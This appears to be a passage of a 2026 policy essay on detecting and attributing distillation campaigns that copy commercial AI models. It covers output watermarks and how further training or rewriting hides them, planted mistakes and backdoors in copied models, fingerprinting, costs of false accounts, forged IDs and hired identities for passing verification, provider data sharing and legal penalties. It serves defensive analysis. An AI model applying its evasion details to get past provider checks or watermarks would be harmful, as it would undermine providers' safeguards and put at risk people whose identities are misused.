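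Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 copies of a marked model on maths solutions. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, their test detected 79 per cent of the copies when the key depended on one preceding token, and 45 per cent when it depended on three. The older counting method detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. Most of the copies that escaped had failed to learn the maths, so they would have been of little use to a competitor.

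These copies were small, with at most 8.2 billion parameters, and every example in their training sets was marked. In a separate trial with the three-token key, the test did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the examples were marked. It detected more than 90 per cent of copies when at least three quarters were marked.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports similar percentages for a different watermark, but of passages rather than models. About 80 per cent of passages from copies of the marked model tested positive, against 1.3 to 1.4 per cent from copies of an unmarked model. One positive passage would be poor evidence, but an investigator can collect thousands. In 1,000 passages, a copy of the marked model would produce about 800 positives and a copy of the unmarked one about 14. The copies of the marked model had again learned only from marked text, in this case 40,000 passages.

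The investigator also has to test a suspected copy on the right subject. Chang and colleagues tested the same 100 copies on questions from several collections, using the three-token key and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. They detected 83 per cent of the copies with the collection used for training, 38 per cent with another set of competition maths questions, 10 per cent with school maths and 1 per cent with ordinary chat. A negative result is therefore evidence against copying only in the subject tested. Query logs can help the investigator choose the subject, because a campaign's prompts show which skills the attacker was trying to copy.

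Claude models released since 2 August 2026 carry a watermark, and Anthropic is adding it to older ones. The watermark covers the API and Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content*. CyberInsider's *Anthropic adds invisible watermarks to Claude generated text* reports that it also covers Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, so switching between these routes doesn't avoid it. But Anthropic says code generally carries less of the mark, because a program may break if one word replaces another. Answers to Kestrel's programming tasks would be harder to trace than essays, unless they came with long explanations.

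### What happens to the mark after copying

Developers rarely release a model straight after training it on another model's answers. They may compress it to make it cheaper to run, use reinforcement learning (rewarding it for correct solutions), or train it on more text. Chang and colleagues applied these treatments to their copies, with these results for the three-token key at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent:

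| Treatment after copying | Detected from the model's answers | Detected from its weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | – |
| Storing the weights at lower precision (8 bits) | 99% | – |
| Setting 10% of the weights to zero | 94% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on school maths | 93% | 100% |
| More training on multilingual maths text | 4% | 100% |
| More training on general reasoning text | 1% | 95% |

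Further training on unmarked text almost completely hid the mark from anyone who could only read the model's answers. Developers often do such training anyway, so the mark might disappear without any attempt to hide it. A company that used the copied answers in the last stage of training would be easier to catch.

The mark was still in the weights, but the test in the last column needs both the weights and the text the copy learned from. Chang and colleagues call this an idealised test, since an outside investigator would not have that text. A provider that had linked a campaign's accounts and kept the answers it sent them would have much of it, and could download the weights of an open model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Evidence from the queries and evidence from the model are therefore more useful together than separately.

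Rewriting the answers before training also hides the watermark from a test of the copied model's answers. Lv, Zhou and colleagues argue in *ReasMark* that watermarks in the wording can't reliably identify copied reasoning, because the student model imitates the method of solving the problem. How much rewriting helps the copier depends on which model does it. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu sent captured reasoning back to Claude to clean it up. Doing that now would give the text a fresh Claude watermark.

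A provider could also put the mark in the model's reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting the reasoning before the customer receives it, so that the answer stays correct but any student model trained on the reasoning carries a signature. It reports reliable detection with no false alarms, but the strength of that result depends on how many innocent models were tested. If none of 50 innocent models sets off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Ranking the real key against decoys avoids this problem because the method itself sets the false-alarm rate.

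Once the provider has generated answers under all 1,000 keys, testing each additional suspect model requires only about a million tokens of its text and some computing. *m*, the cost of one more identification, is therefore low, provided that the provider marked its answers in time. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) criticises watermark methods for this requirement, since a mark introduced today can't identify answers collected last year.

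### Deliberate mistakes and useless facts

Before chatbots, researchers tried a more direct kind of mark. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) proposed deliberately giving a few wrong answers to customers of a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories. Software combines each query with a secret key to produce a code. Part of the code determines whether to alter the answer, and the rest determines which wrong answer to give. The same query always gets the same reply, so repeating it doesn't expose an altered answer.

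A model trained on these replies also learns the mistakes. A judge can later put the questions whose answers were altered, called the trigger set, to a suspect model and count how many of the same mistakes it makes. If an unrelated model had a one in ten chance of giving any particular wrong answer, its chance of matching twenty in a row would be one in 10²⁰, roughly the level of confidence that Szyller and colleagues reported. They altered fewer than 0.5 per cent of answers, and the service's accuracy fell by 0.03 to 0.5 per cent.

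The method suits language models less well. Honest customers receive the mistakes too, and a company selling medical or programming help would struggle to defend one deliberate error in every 200 answers. Szyller and colleagues also assumed that the copier does not know the right answers, but Kestrel could run each program it received and discard those that failed, which would remove most of the trigger set. *HoneypotNet*, a later method of the same family, alters a classifier's outputs so that a copy trained on them acquires a hidden backdoor.

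*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) proposes planting knowledge in the answers sent to customers whose queries resemble extraction. The defence adds a sentence that mentions an obscure topic, such as an abandoned medical theory. Copying software that bases its next question on the last answer will ask about the topic, and each reply mentions three more. In tests with GPT-4.1 as the target, this reduced the copy's agreement with the original by 6.2 per cent on average.

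Dai and Dong designed the planted facts to waste the copier's queries. The facts can't show where a model came from, because they are true and a suspect model could have learned them from a book. An invented fact would be much better evidence, but the provider would have to lie to everyone it suspected. That would include many students, because Dai and Dong's detector judges customers by the length of their questions, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long they keep asking.

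*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a related method for published text. The text's owner inserts sequences that readers won't notice, called canaries, and later probes a model for signs that it has learned them. The designers controlled the method's false-positive rate because they want courts to accept the result.

### When one model resembles another

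People can notice that one model resembles another without any preparation by the provider, as users did with R1 and ChatGPT. A model may even give a competitor's name when asked what it is. That answer is weak evidence of copying, because the model could have learned it from the many conversations on the web in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT. A developer can also correct the answer with a little extra training, so a model that doesn't name a competitor may still have been copied.

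A model's account of itself can also be partly wrong. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) began with models that had deliberately planted habits, trained student models on their outputs, and tried to get the students to report those habits. One original model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Its students often said they favoured AI safety researchers in general, which is close but would identify the wrong group. A few students also gave false reasons for their habits. One correctly reported that it put arrays of numbers in its answers, but sometimes wrongly said they were a watermark.

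Better tests measure the resemblance without asking the model about itself. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) trained a Llama model on 2,472 multiple-choice answers from a Mistral model. The paper's fingerprinting test scored 0.31 before the copying and 0.88 after on AUC, where 0.5 means that a test can't tell copies from unrelated models and 1 means that it always can. At 0.88, the test would rank an unrelated model above a real copy about one time in eight.

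In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat and Chen (2026) try to determine which of several possible teachers a model learned from. This is very hard with only the finished model, but feasible with an earlier version to compare it to. Suppose Kestrel's old model gave text from teacher A an average log-probability of −1.40 per token, and text from teacher B −1.00. In the new model, the figures are −1.05 and −0.90. The new model still assigns B's text a higher probability, but the score for A's text rose by 0.35 and the score for B's by only 0.10, which points to A. The accused companies have published several generations of their models, so investigators often have a suitable earlier version. Rawat and Chen also use a peculiarity in the characters that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models produce.

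### Could the mark name the account?

DAWN's marks were meant to identify the customer as well as the original model, because the provider knows which altered answers it sent to each customer. This works best when customers ask different questions. If two laboratories submit the same public collection of maths problems, they receive the same altered answers, so those answers can't show which laboratory made the copy.

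Splitting a campaign over many accounts also means that each account receives fewer altered answers. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges, so if 0.5 per cent of answers were altered, each account would have received about three. If each altered answer given to an unrelated account has a one-in-ten chance of turning up in the suspect model, all three will turn up for one account in 1,000, or about 24 of 24,000 unrelated accounts, by luck.

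Claude's watermark contains no information about the customer, and Anthropic tells users that nobody can trace it to a person, organisation or conversation. To identify accounts through a watermark, a provider would have to give each account its own key and abandon any promise that the watermark can't be traced to users.

Pooling outputs from many accounts would then dilute each account's mark. If Kestrel's two million tasks came equally from 400 accounts with separate keys, each key would mark 0.25 per cent of the training set, far below the 10 per cent at which Chang and colleagues' test was still no better than chance. Their result may not carry over exactly, because the number of marked examples might matter as well as the share, and each key would mark 5,000 examples in Kestrel's set, compared with only 190 in theirs. But tests on a model trained on outputs from thousands of accounts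 are still unlikely to identify each account separately.

A provider could reduce the dilution by giving the same key to all the accounts it had linked. In the Kestrel example, it linked 380 of the transfer station's 400 accounts, which would supply 95 per cent of the tasks. If that key later showed up in Kestrel's model and in no other, the provider would have good evidence that Kestrel's data came through the station, even though the station kept no customer records. This would get the investigation past the step where it stalled. In the meantime, the provider would have to leave the accounts open and keep sending them answers that might train a competitor.

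### From "trained on Claude" to "ran the campaign"

Even an undisputed positive test doesn't show how the marked text got into the model's training data. The false-positive rate is only the chance that the test flags a model that never learned from marked text.

Kestrel could have found the watermarked text on the public web. According to Anthropic, the watermark stays in text that people copy and paste, so anyone who collects a page with a marked essay or forum answer also gets the watermark in their training data. The test's insensitivity helps here, because stray web pages are unlikely to make up most of a company's maths examples, and the test might miss a smaller share. But a public dataset consisting entirely of Claude's reasoning could easily make up most of them, and such datasets exist on Hugging Face.

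Kestrel could also have bought a transfer station's logs, and the mark would be as strong as if Kestrel had sent every query itself. Fedasiuk mentions data-labelling firms in third countries as another route. Kestrel might not know, or might prefer not to know, how such a firm produced its data. Buying the logs or the data may still be wrongful, but it is a different act from running a network of false accounts.

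The last possibility is a chain of models, in which one company extracts from Claude and releases its model openly. Kestrel can then download that model and train on its answers without querying Claude or breaking the other company's terms. Fedasiuk would treat distillation from a deliberately open model as fair competition. It is uncertain how much of the mark would survive a second copying, since Chang and colleagues' copies all learned directly from the marked model. Resemblance might also pass down the chain, so a test that compared Kestrel's model only with American ones could misidentify its teacher.

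Such chains may run in both directions. China's commerce ministry said in July 2026 that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). If that is true, an American company's model could pick up Claude's habits from a Chinese model even if the company never extracted anything from Anthropic.

Other evidence can help narrow down where the copied model's training text came from. If the provider changed its watermark key every month, the watermark would show which month the answers were written, and the provider could compare that with the dates of a known campaign. A match with the particular answers sent to one group of accounts would make public web text a much less likely source. Neither kind of evidence would distinguish a company that ordered the campaign from one that later bought its results,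 because the training text could be identical.

### The watermarks of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was "finding watermarks" of American language models in many Chinese ones. He threatened to sanction laboratories that had built their models on theft. In the remark about watermarks, which Fedasiuk quotes, Bessent didn't identify any of the models or explain how anyone tested them.

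Bessent also said that day that the administration would investigate whether Chinese models were distilled from American ones, according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026). He had evidently announced findings before the investigation was finished. The next day, science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Claude Fable while evading detection. That allegation is about how Moonshot accessed the model, so supporting it would require evidence from accounts and networks.

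The watermark Anthropic has described can't explain Bessent's remark. Anthropic announced it as a feature of future models on 14 August, more than three weeks after the remark, and Moonshot had already released Kimi K3 by then. Anthropic could have been using an earlier, undisclosed mark, but nothing in its announcement suggests this.

Google is a more plausible source. In 2024, its researchers published the method that Claude's watermark uses, after testing it on some of Gemini's traffic. The US agencies later listed Gemini models among those that Chinese companies had copied. Bessent may also have used "watermarks" loosely, to mean that models call themselves Claude or write like ChatGPT, which would be much weaker evidence than a keyed watermark.

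Chinese officials and experts didn't engage with the technical claim either. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the American statements reflected politicians' anxiety about China's progress and would make technological cooperation harder. When Fedasiuk wrote in August, the evidence for attribution still came from the laboratories themselves. Fedasiuk wanted the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or an independent equivalent, to learn to verify these attacks and distinguish them from training on open data.

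Such a body would need to know how many tests the government had run and how many were positive. If officials checked 50 Chinese models for ten American watermarks at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, they should expect about five positives even if no company had copied anything. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, they should expect about one false positive in every two such surveys. The examiner should also run the same tests on models from American companies that nobody accuses of extraction. If some of those tested positive for a competitor's watermark, the indirect routes would be common, and a positive result for Kimi K3 would be much weaker evidence that Moonshot had used false accounts.

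## Can identity checks make new accounts expensive?

Query monitors and model tests are useful only once a campaign has started collecting answers. A provider can act earlier by asking customers to prove who they are before it serves them. These identity checks, often called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, could make each replacement account more expensive and could also give an investigator a name, though they are better at the first than the second.

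### Why one party can pose as many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines false identities in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers share work such as storing files. A network might keep copies of a file on five machines so that one dishonest owner can't destroy it, but this fails if the same person owns all five. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for people, one party can always pose as several, except under conditions that no large system could realistically meet.

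The only direct way for two parties to show that they are distinct is to do something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so someone with a thousand times that participant's resources can pass as a thousand participants. Likewise, if an account has to be affordable to a student with $20, a company with $20,000 can open a thousand.

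That limit disappears if the tests happen at different times, because a cheat can pass one and then reuse the same resources for the next. Online registration usually works this way. A phone that receives a code for one account today can receive a code for another tomorrow, unless the provider keeps track of the number. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, since a cheat with enough false identities can use them to vouch for any number of others.

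A provider has an advantage over a peer-to-peer network because it alone decides who gets an account. But it doesn't know who its customers are, so it relies on phone companies, banks and governments to identify them, and its checks are no more reliable than theirs. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate false identities, but that Douceur offers no way to ensure that the authority gives each party only one identity. In practice, a provider can't prevent every false identity, so its defence depends on how much they cost attackers.

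### What a false identity costs

The simplest check is a code sent to the customer's phone. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes for other people, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what they charge for more than 500 websites and apps. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the average price over the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. It attributes the higher prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID to buy one.

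A campaign can buy its phone numbers in the cheapest country the provider serves. If Anthropic refused every Japanese number, a campaign that uses British numbers would pay no more than before. Strict rules in one country therefore do little for a provider with customers all over the world.

The listed price of a verification can be lower than its real cost. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one big seller and more than 90 per cent with another. If the buyer has to pay for failures, a $0.26 verification that works 21 per cent of the time costs an average of $1.24 per success. Much of the difference in success rates came from the type of phone number. Platforms recognise and block many of the cheap virtual numbers sold to businesses, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

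For *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven merchants, at 8.5 to 50 cents each. Such accounts generally cost 10 to 100 times as much as accounts without a verified phone, so the phone check had raised the price considerably, but a company could still easily afford it. All the accounts worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68 per cent of them within a month.

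During the study, the market price of accounts fell by 30 to 40 per cent. Merchants had found a supply of free internet phone numbers and were registering several accounts with each. In January, Google blocked some of these numbers and limited others to one account each, and the price returned to its earlier level. The researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April. The carrier that had supplied the phone numbers for 80 per cent of the earlier accounts supplied them for only 12 per cent of the new ones. Some merchants had moved to internet phone services that Google hadn't seen before.

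The crackdown closed a loophole but didn't make accounts more expensive than they had been before merchants found it. Google couldn't block every carrier that merchants used without also blocking honest people. Even at the most abused carrier, 41 per cent of registrations were good, and at the next seven, 91 to 99 per cent were.

Thomas and colleagues recommend watching black-market prices for early signs that a defence is failing. An AI provider could do the same by regularly buying black-market accounts for its own service. It would then know the price of a replacement account, which is a large part of *d*, the attacker's cost of one more disguise.

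Laws against the sellers have also had a limited effect so far. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers, but sellers based in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries. Britain passed Europe's first law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the Cambridge team hopes to measure its effect on prices once it is in force.

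### Documents and live faces

Government documents are harder to obtain in bulk than phone numbers. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some customers for photo ID and a live selfie. Qian describes Claude as the first major consumer AI service with checks this strict.

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for verification only in certain cases, such as when someone wants a particular feature or a routine check raises a concern. The customer must hold a physical ID up to a camera. Scans, screenshots and digital IDs don't count. A person verifying for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

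Sellers have responded to identity checks with forged documents and hired people. Qian reports that AI services can produce fake IDs that pass verification on major platforms, and that criminals have used deepfakes to pass face checks remotely. If forgery fails, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa or Latin America and pay people there to complete the check.

Nobody has published a reliable price for a Claude account verified in this way. The closest comparison is Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to establish that each user is a different person. Qian reports that middlemen obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya, and that the scans sold for under $30. At $30, an identity would cost more than 100 times as much as an American phone verification and 300 times as much as a British one.

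Shortly after the checks began, Osawa suggested in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that they might soon end Claude's quiet success among businesses in China. Early evidence points to a smaller effect. In May, Qian found that transfer stations were still selling access at about a tenth of the official price. She had also used Claude from mainland China, through a VPN to Singapore, without being asked for ID. The Alibaba campaign described in Anthropic's June letter, which used roughly 25,000 accounts, also began after the checks were introduced.

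This doesn't show that the checks are useless, because Anthropic hasn't said how many of those accounts it asked for ID. Stations may also have had a stock of accounts opened before April. TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access for Chinese users* (2026) predicted that the checks would make older accounts valuable. If stations did have such a stock, the price of access might rise only after Anthropic has banned or checked much of it.

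### How expensive would an account have to be?

An attacker pays for the queries as well as the accounts, so even a large increase in the price of an account may have little effect on the total. Suppose an account handles *n* exchanges before the provider closes it, each exchange uses *t* tokens, and each token costs *p*. Replacing the account doubles the attacker's bill if the new account costs

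*A* = *n* × *t* × *p*

Nathan Lambert estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the campaigns Anthropic reported in February involved 150 to 400 billion tokens. Divided among 16 million exchanges, that gives a rough value for *t* of 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, an exchange costs between 14 and 38 cents. The accounts in the June letter about Alibaba averaged 1,152 exchanges, so each account's queries would cost roughly $160 to $430. Replacing an account would have to cost the same amount to double the attacker's bill.

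The answer changes a great deal with the price of tokens and the life of the account:

| Exchanges before the account closes | Where the number comes from | Break-even price at $15 per million tokens | Break-even price at $1.50 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | Average in Moonshot's relay | $8–21 | $0.80–2.10 |
| 670 | Average in the February report | $94–251 | $9–25 |
| 1,152 | Average in the June letter | $162–432 | $16–43 |
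| 6,000 | A week at the rate of Alibaba's busiest day | $840–2,250 | $84–225 |
| 25,700 | Thirty days at that rate | $3,600–9,600 | $360–960 |

In the June example, a $0.26 phone verification would add less than 0.2 per cent to the cost of the queries, and a $30 identity would add 7 to 19 per cent. For the $30 identity to double the bill, the provider would have to close each account after about 80 to 210 exchanges, which a programmer with a coding assistant might reach in a day or two. The provider would therefore need a detector that was very fast and seldom mistook programmers for attackers.

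The last column repeats the calculation for access at a tenth of the official price, which transfer stations often charge. At that price, a customer would pay a station only $16 to $43 for 1,152 exchanges. A station that spent $30 on every account would probably have to raise its prices, keep its accounts working longer, or find other income, such as by selling its customers' logs. It could also switch to stolen accounts, whose real owners have already passed whatever checks the provider requires. The price of a stolen account therefore limits how far identity checks can raise the price of a false one.

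Attackers can also respond by using fewer accounts. Moonshot's relay spread its traffic over far more accounts than it needed, and a company in Moonshot's position could send more traffic through each one if accounts became expensive. The heavier traffic would make each account easier to notice, so identity checks and monitoring work best together. Closing accounts twice as quickly raises the attacker's bill as much as doubling the price of an identity.

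Even a doubled bill might not stop a large company. At the assumed prices, the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter would have cost between $4 million and $11 million, or between $8 million and $22 million if doubled. CNAS puts the cost of a major training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that expected the answers to improve its model noticeably would probably pay the doubled bill.

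A student using the same station might not. If higher prices drove away ordinary customers, the traffic that hides a campaign would shrink. In the earlier example, Kestrel accounted for 2 million of its station's 20 million queries. If half of the other queries disappeared, Kestrel's share would rise from 10 to 18 per cent, and its programming tasks would be somewhat easier to find.

### When the verified name belongs to a stranger

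Suppose an agent working for Kestrel's transfer station pays a taxi driver in Nairobi to open an account. The driver shows a genuine licence and takes a live selfie that matches the photo on it, and the provider records the driver's real name. The agent then gives the login to the station, which uses the account for Kestrel's queries.

The check has correctly identified the person who opened the account, as designed. But the provider still doesn't know who runs the station or who is buying the answers. Anyone relying on the verified name would accuse the driver, who may have met only the agent and may never have heard of Kestrel.

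The name is still useful. An investigator could ask the driver who did the recruiting, although that would probably require help from the Kenyan police and might lead only to another middleman. If the same face or document appeared on several accounts, the provider could link them. And if the provider allows each person only one account, the station has to find a new person every time it loses an account.

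Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who customers are, but its contracts let its partners use the data for fraud prevention, which might include searching for repeated faces.

A provider could make hired identities more expensive by repeating the check. For networks that test each member's storage space, Douceur proposed repeatedly requesting different pieces of the stored data, so a cheat can't reuse the same space for another identity. An AI provider could similarly ask for a new selfie at unpredictable times. The station would then need to keep the driver available, perhaps for months, instead of paying for a single afternoon. Honest customers would also have to stop work to take selfies, so a provider would want to do this only when it had some reason for suspicion.

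Business verification has the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese firms were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It responded by barring any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. But a legal name, an address and a registration number don't show who owns a business. Even complete ownership records wouldn't help if an independent contractor bought the answers and sold them to Kestrel.

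The people whose faces are used also take a risk. Qian points out that the buyer of a face scan can reuse it to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes, leaving the seller with the legal trouble. Stricter checks by AI companies would increase demand for these scans.

### Sharing signals between providers

An identity costs less per account if the buyer can use it more than once. The Cambridge researchers found that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, and that sellers recover its cost on the popular ones before profiting from the rest. If a $30 identity works at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it costs $10 per account. If the three companies shared their bans, a ban by one could make the identity worthless at all three.

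The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, already enables some sharing between its members. CNAS proposes adding a common database that members can check in real time. It compares the idea to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members exchange hashes of terrorist material so that each can remove its own copies quickly. CNAS recommends admitting aggregators such as OpenRouter to the Frontier Model Forum for this purpose, and notes that xAI, the maker of Grok, was not a member as of June 2026.

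Companies have held back from sharing threat information partly because cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns", since it is technical and doesn't reveal prices or similar secrets. Congress added an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information in 2015. But CNAS points out that extraction doesn't clearly fall under these rules, because the attacker is misusing a commercial service rather than breaking into a network.

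The reasoning behind the 2014 statement seems to apply equally to a list of suspicious payment cards or IP addresses. Competitors would take a greater risk if they agreed to refuse a customer, especially one that also competed with them. They could reduce this risk by sharing only the evidence and letting each company decide how to respond.

The other obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law that distinguishes between the contents of communications and other records about a customer. Its ban on disclosing those other records, in 18 U.S.C. 2702(a)(3), applies only to disclosure to a government, and section 2702(c)(6) expressly permits a provider to give them "to any person other than a governmental entity". For much of what providers want to share, the text is therefore clearer than CNAS suggests when it calls the Act's application to sharing across the industry "unsettled".

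Anthropic could therefore give OpenAI an account's email address, IP addresses, payment details and query times without violating this part of the Act. Anthropic would not have to show an emergency or get the customer's consent. Whether the Act covers AI services is debatable, but this part wouldn't prohibit the sharing either way.

The main uncertainty is about prompts. The Act generally forbids disclosing the contents of a communication, which it defines broadly to include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning." CNAS counts a hashed prompt as non-content. A court might disagree, because anyone who already has the prompt can compute its hash and learn whether a particular customer sent it. A summary of what an account asked about would be even harder to defend as non-content.

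An exception allows a provider to disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. Anthropic could reasonably rely on it when investigating an attack on Claude. It is less clear that Amazon could use it to give Anthropic a customer's prompts, because the property at risk would be Anthropic's. Official guidance on both questions would be useful.

Guidance would also help with sharing that involves the government. Section 2702(c)(6) doesn't allow companies to give customer records to the NSA or any other government agency, so they would need a different exception to do so. A database open only to companies is legally simpler than one that officials can search.

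The companies' promises may be more restrictive than the Act. Anthropic tells customers that it shares their identity data only with its fraud prevention partners and in response to valid legal demands. Sending OpenAI a list of banned passport numbers would appear to break that promise, even though the Act permits it. Anthropic could change its terms for new customers. Or it could exchange only information that the promise doesn't cover, such as IP addresses, but that is also the information attackers can replace most cheaply.

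### What honest customers would pay

Checking everybody would be a wasteful way to raise an attacker's costs. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them false, and each check costs it $1. Checking every account would cost the provider $10 million. If each false account needed a $30 identity, the attackers would pay only $750,000. If a monitor instead picked out 100,000 accounts to check, including 20,000 of the false ones, the provider would spend $100,000 and the attackers $600,000.

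Selective checks also make weak evidence more useful. One version of Khilar's query monitor would have flagged about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of 100,000. Banning them all would be hard to justify, but asking for ID is much milder. According to TechNode, the check takes no more than five minutes, so the 160 customers would lose at most about 13 hours in total. A station whose accounts were flagged would have to produce a different person for each account.

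But some honest customers can't pass these checks. Anthropic doesn't accept expired documents, temporary paper IDs or digital driving licences, which rules out someone waiting for a replacement licence who has no other ID. A customer who fails can try again and then ask Anthropic for help.

TechNode reported that the checks exclude Chinese users without passports, although Anthropic's instructions say it accepts national identity cards from most countries. The checks are partly meant to exclude people in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. But a document usually shows a person's nationality, not where they are or who employs them. A check that treated a Chinese passport as a sign of extraction would exclude legitimate customers, such as a Chinese engineer working in Toronto, while admitting the taxi driver.

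Sharing signals would make mistakes more serious. Currently, a customer whom Anthropic wrongly bans can use another company's model. If the other providers acted automatically on Anthropic's ban, a small software business could lose access to all the leading American models at once. It might not know which company to appeal to, whereas a large company could call its account manager.

A provider could raise the price of a new account without asking for documents by requiring a deposit, which it would keep if it closed the account for fraud. A $200 deposit would be within the break-even range for the June campaign. But Douceur's limit applies too, because many students couldn't spare $200, whereas Kestrel could pay for hundreds of accounts. A mistaken ban would also cost an innocent customer $200 until an appeal succeeded.

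The risk to customers' privacy depends on what the provider keeps. Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, holds the IDs and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example during an appeal. If thieves stole these records, customers could replace their IDs, but the stolen selfies would remain a risk because people can't change their faces.

Anthropic uses a more private method to check customers' ages. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, an outside company, Yoti, examines the selfie or document and deletes it immediately, and Anthropic receives only a pass or fail. An outside company could also confirm that a customer is a real person who doesn't already have an account, without telling the provider who the customer is. This would be less private than the age check, because the company would have to keep some code derived from the face or document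 to recognise repeat customers.

Such a system would make false accounts about as expensive as Anthropic's present one does, because the station would still need a new person for each account. The provider would not have the names, which matters less when many of them belong to hired strangers. But it would also lose the chance to find out from the taxi driver who arranged the job.

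## How much proof does each penalty need, and who can obtain it?

Suppose the provider finds the taxi driver, the driver names the agent, and the agent has heard that the transfer station's biggest customer is Kestrel. The provider could reasonably ban every account the agent arranged. A newspaper would want another source before printing Kestrel's name. A prosecutor would have two witnesses who took money to deceive the provider. Neither has met anyone from Kestrel.

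Penalties differ in their standard of proof, in who weighs the evidence, and in whether the accused company may see it.

### Six penalties

| Penalty | Who decides | Proof needed | Classified evidence? | How the target can contest it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The provider | Whatever its terms allow, often just suspicion | Rarely available | Appeal to the provider | The account |
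| Public naming | The provider or a government agency | Whatever the accuser is willing to defend | An agency can rely on it without publishing it | Public denial, or a defamation suit against a private accuser | Reputation, customers and investors |
| Entity List | A committee of officials led by Commerce | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Yes | Petition to the same committee, with little court review | Supplies of American goods, software and technology |
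| Blocking sanctions | The Treasury | Reason to believe the target meets the criteria in an order or statute | Yes, and a judge can read it in private | Petition to the Treasury, or a lawsuit in which the judge usually defers to it | Assets within US jurisdiction and all dealings with Americans |
| Civil judgment | A judge or jury | More likely than not | No, the defendant sees the evidence | Full defence and appeal | Money, and orders against the defendant |
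| Criminal conviction | Usually a jury | Beyond reasonable doubt | Only in a form the defence can see | Full defence and appeal | Prison, fines and confiscated profits |

Lin argues that a more severe response should require more confidence, but American law only partly follows this rule. For example, the Treasury can bar a company from dollar transactions on less proof than Anthropic would need to recover the price of a few thousand queries in court.

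To add a company to the Entity List, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. They could therefore list Moonshot without proving that it ran any particular campaign. The committee that manages the list adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Congress has exempted these decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, so a listed company can argue little more in court than that the listing was unconstitutional or that Commerce exceeded its powers.

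The ordinary review can block a listing that has too little evidence behind it, as it did for Xiaomi on a different list. In January 2021, the Pentagon named Xiaomi as a company with military ties, which would have barred Americans from buying its shares. A federal judge examined the Pentagon's reasons, which included a government award to Xiaomi's founder, and blocked the listing in March because the evidence was too thin. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list in May.

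A listing may also not cover companies that the listed party owns. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), Commerce's export control office, suspended a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates. The suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 and may be extended. Without that rule, officials have to discover a shell company and name it separately.

The Treasury can impose blocking sanctions without a trial, and they automatically cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) mentions that in January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing security firm that the US government had linked to the hacking group Flax Typhoon.

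A company that Anthropic falsely accused in public could sue for defamation. Suing would be risky for a guilty company, because truth is a defence and Anthropic could demand the company's training records to prove the accusation. US agencies don't face that threat, since federal law doesn't allow defamation suits against the government. The NSA, CISA and FBI were therefore able to name six companies in September without having to defend their evidence, including its mistaken dates, to anyone.

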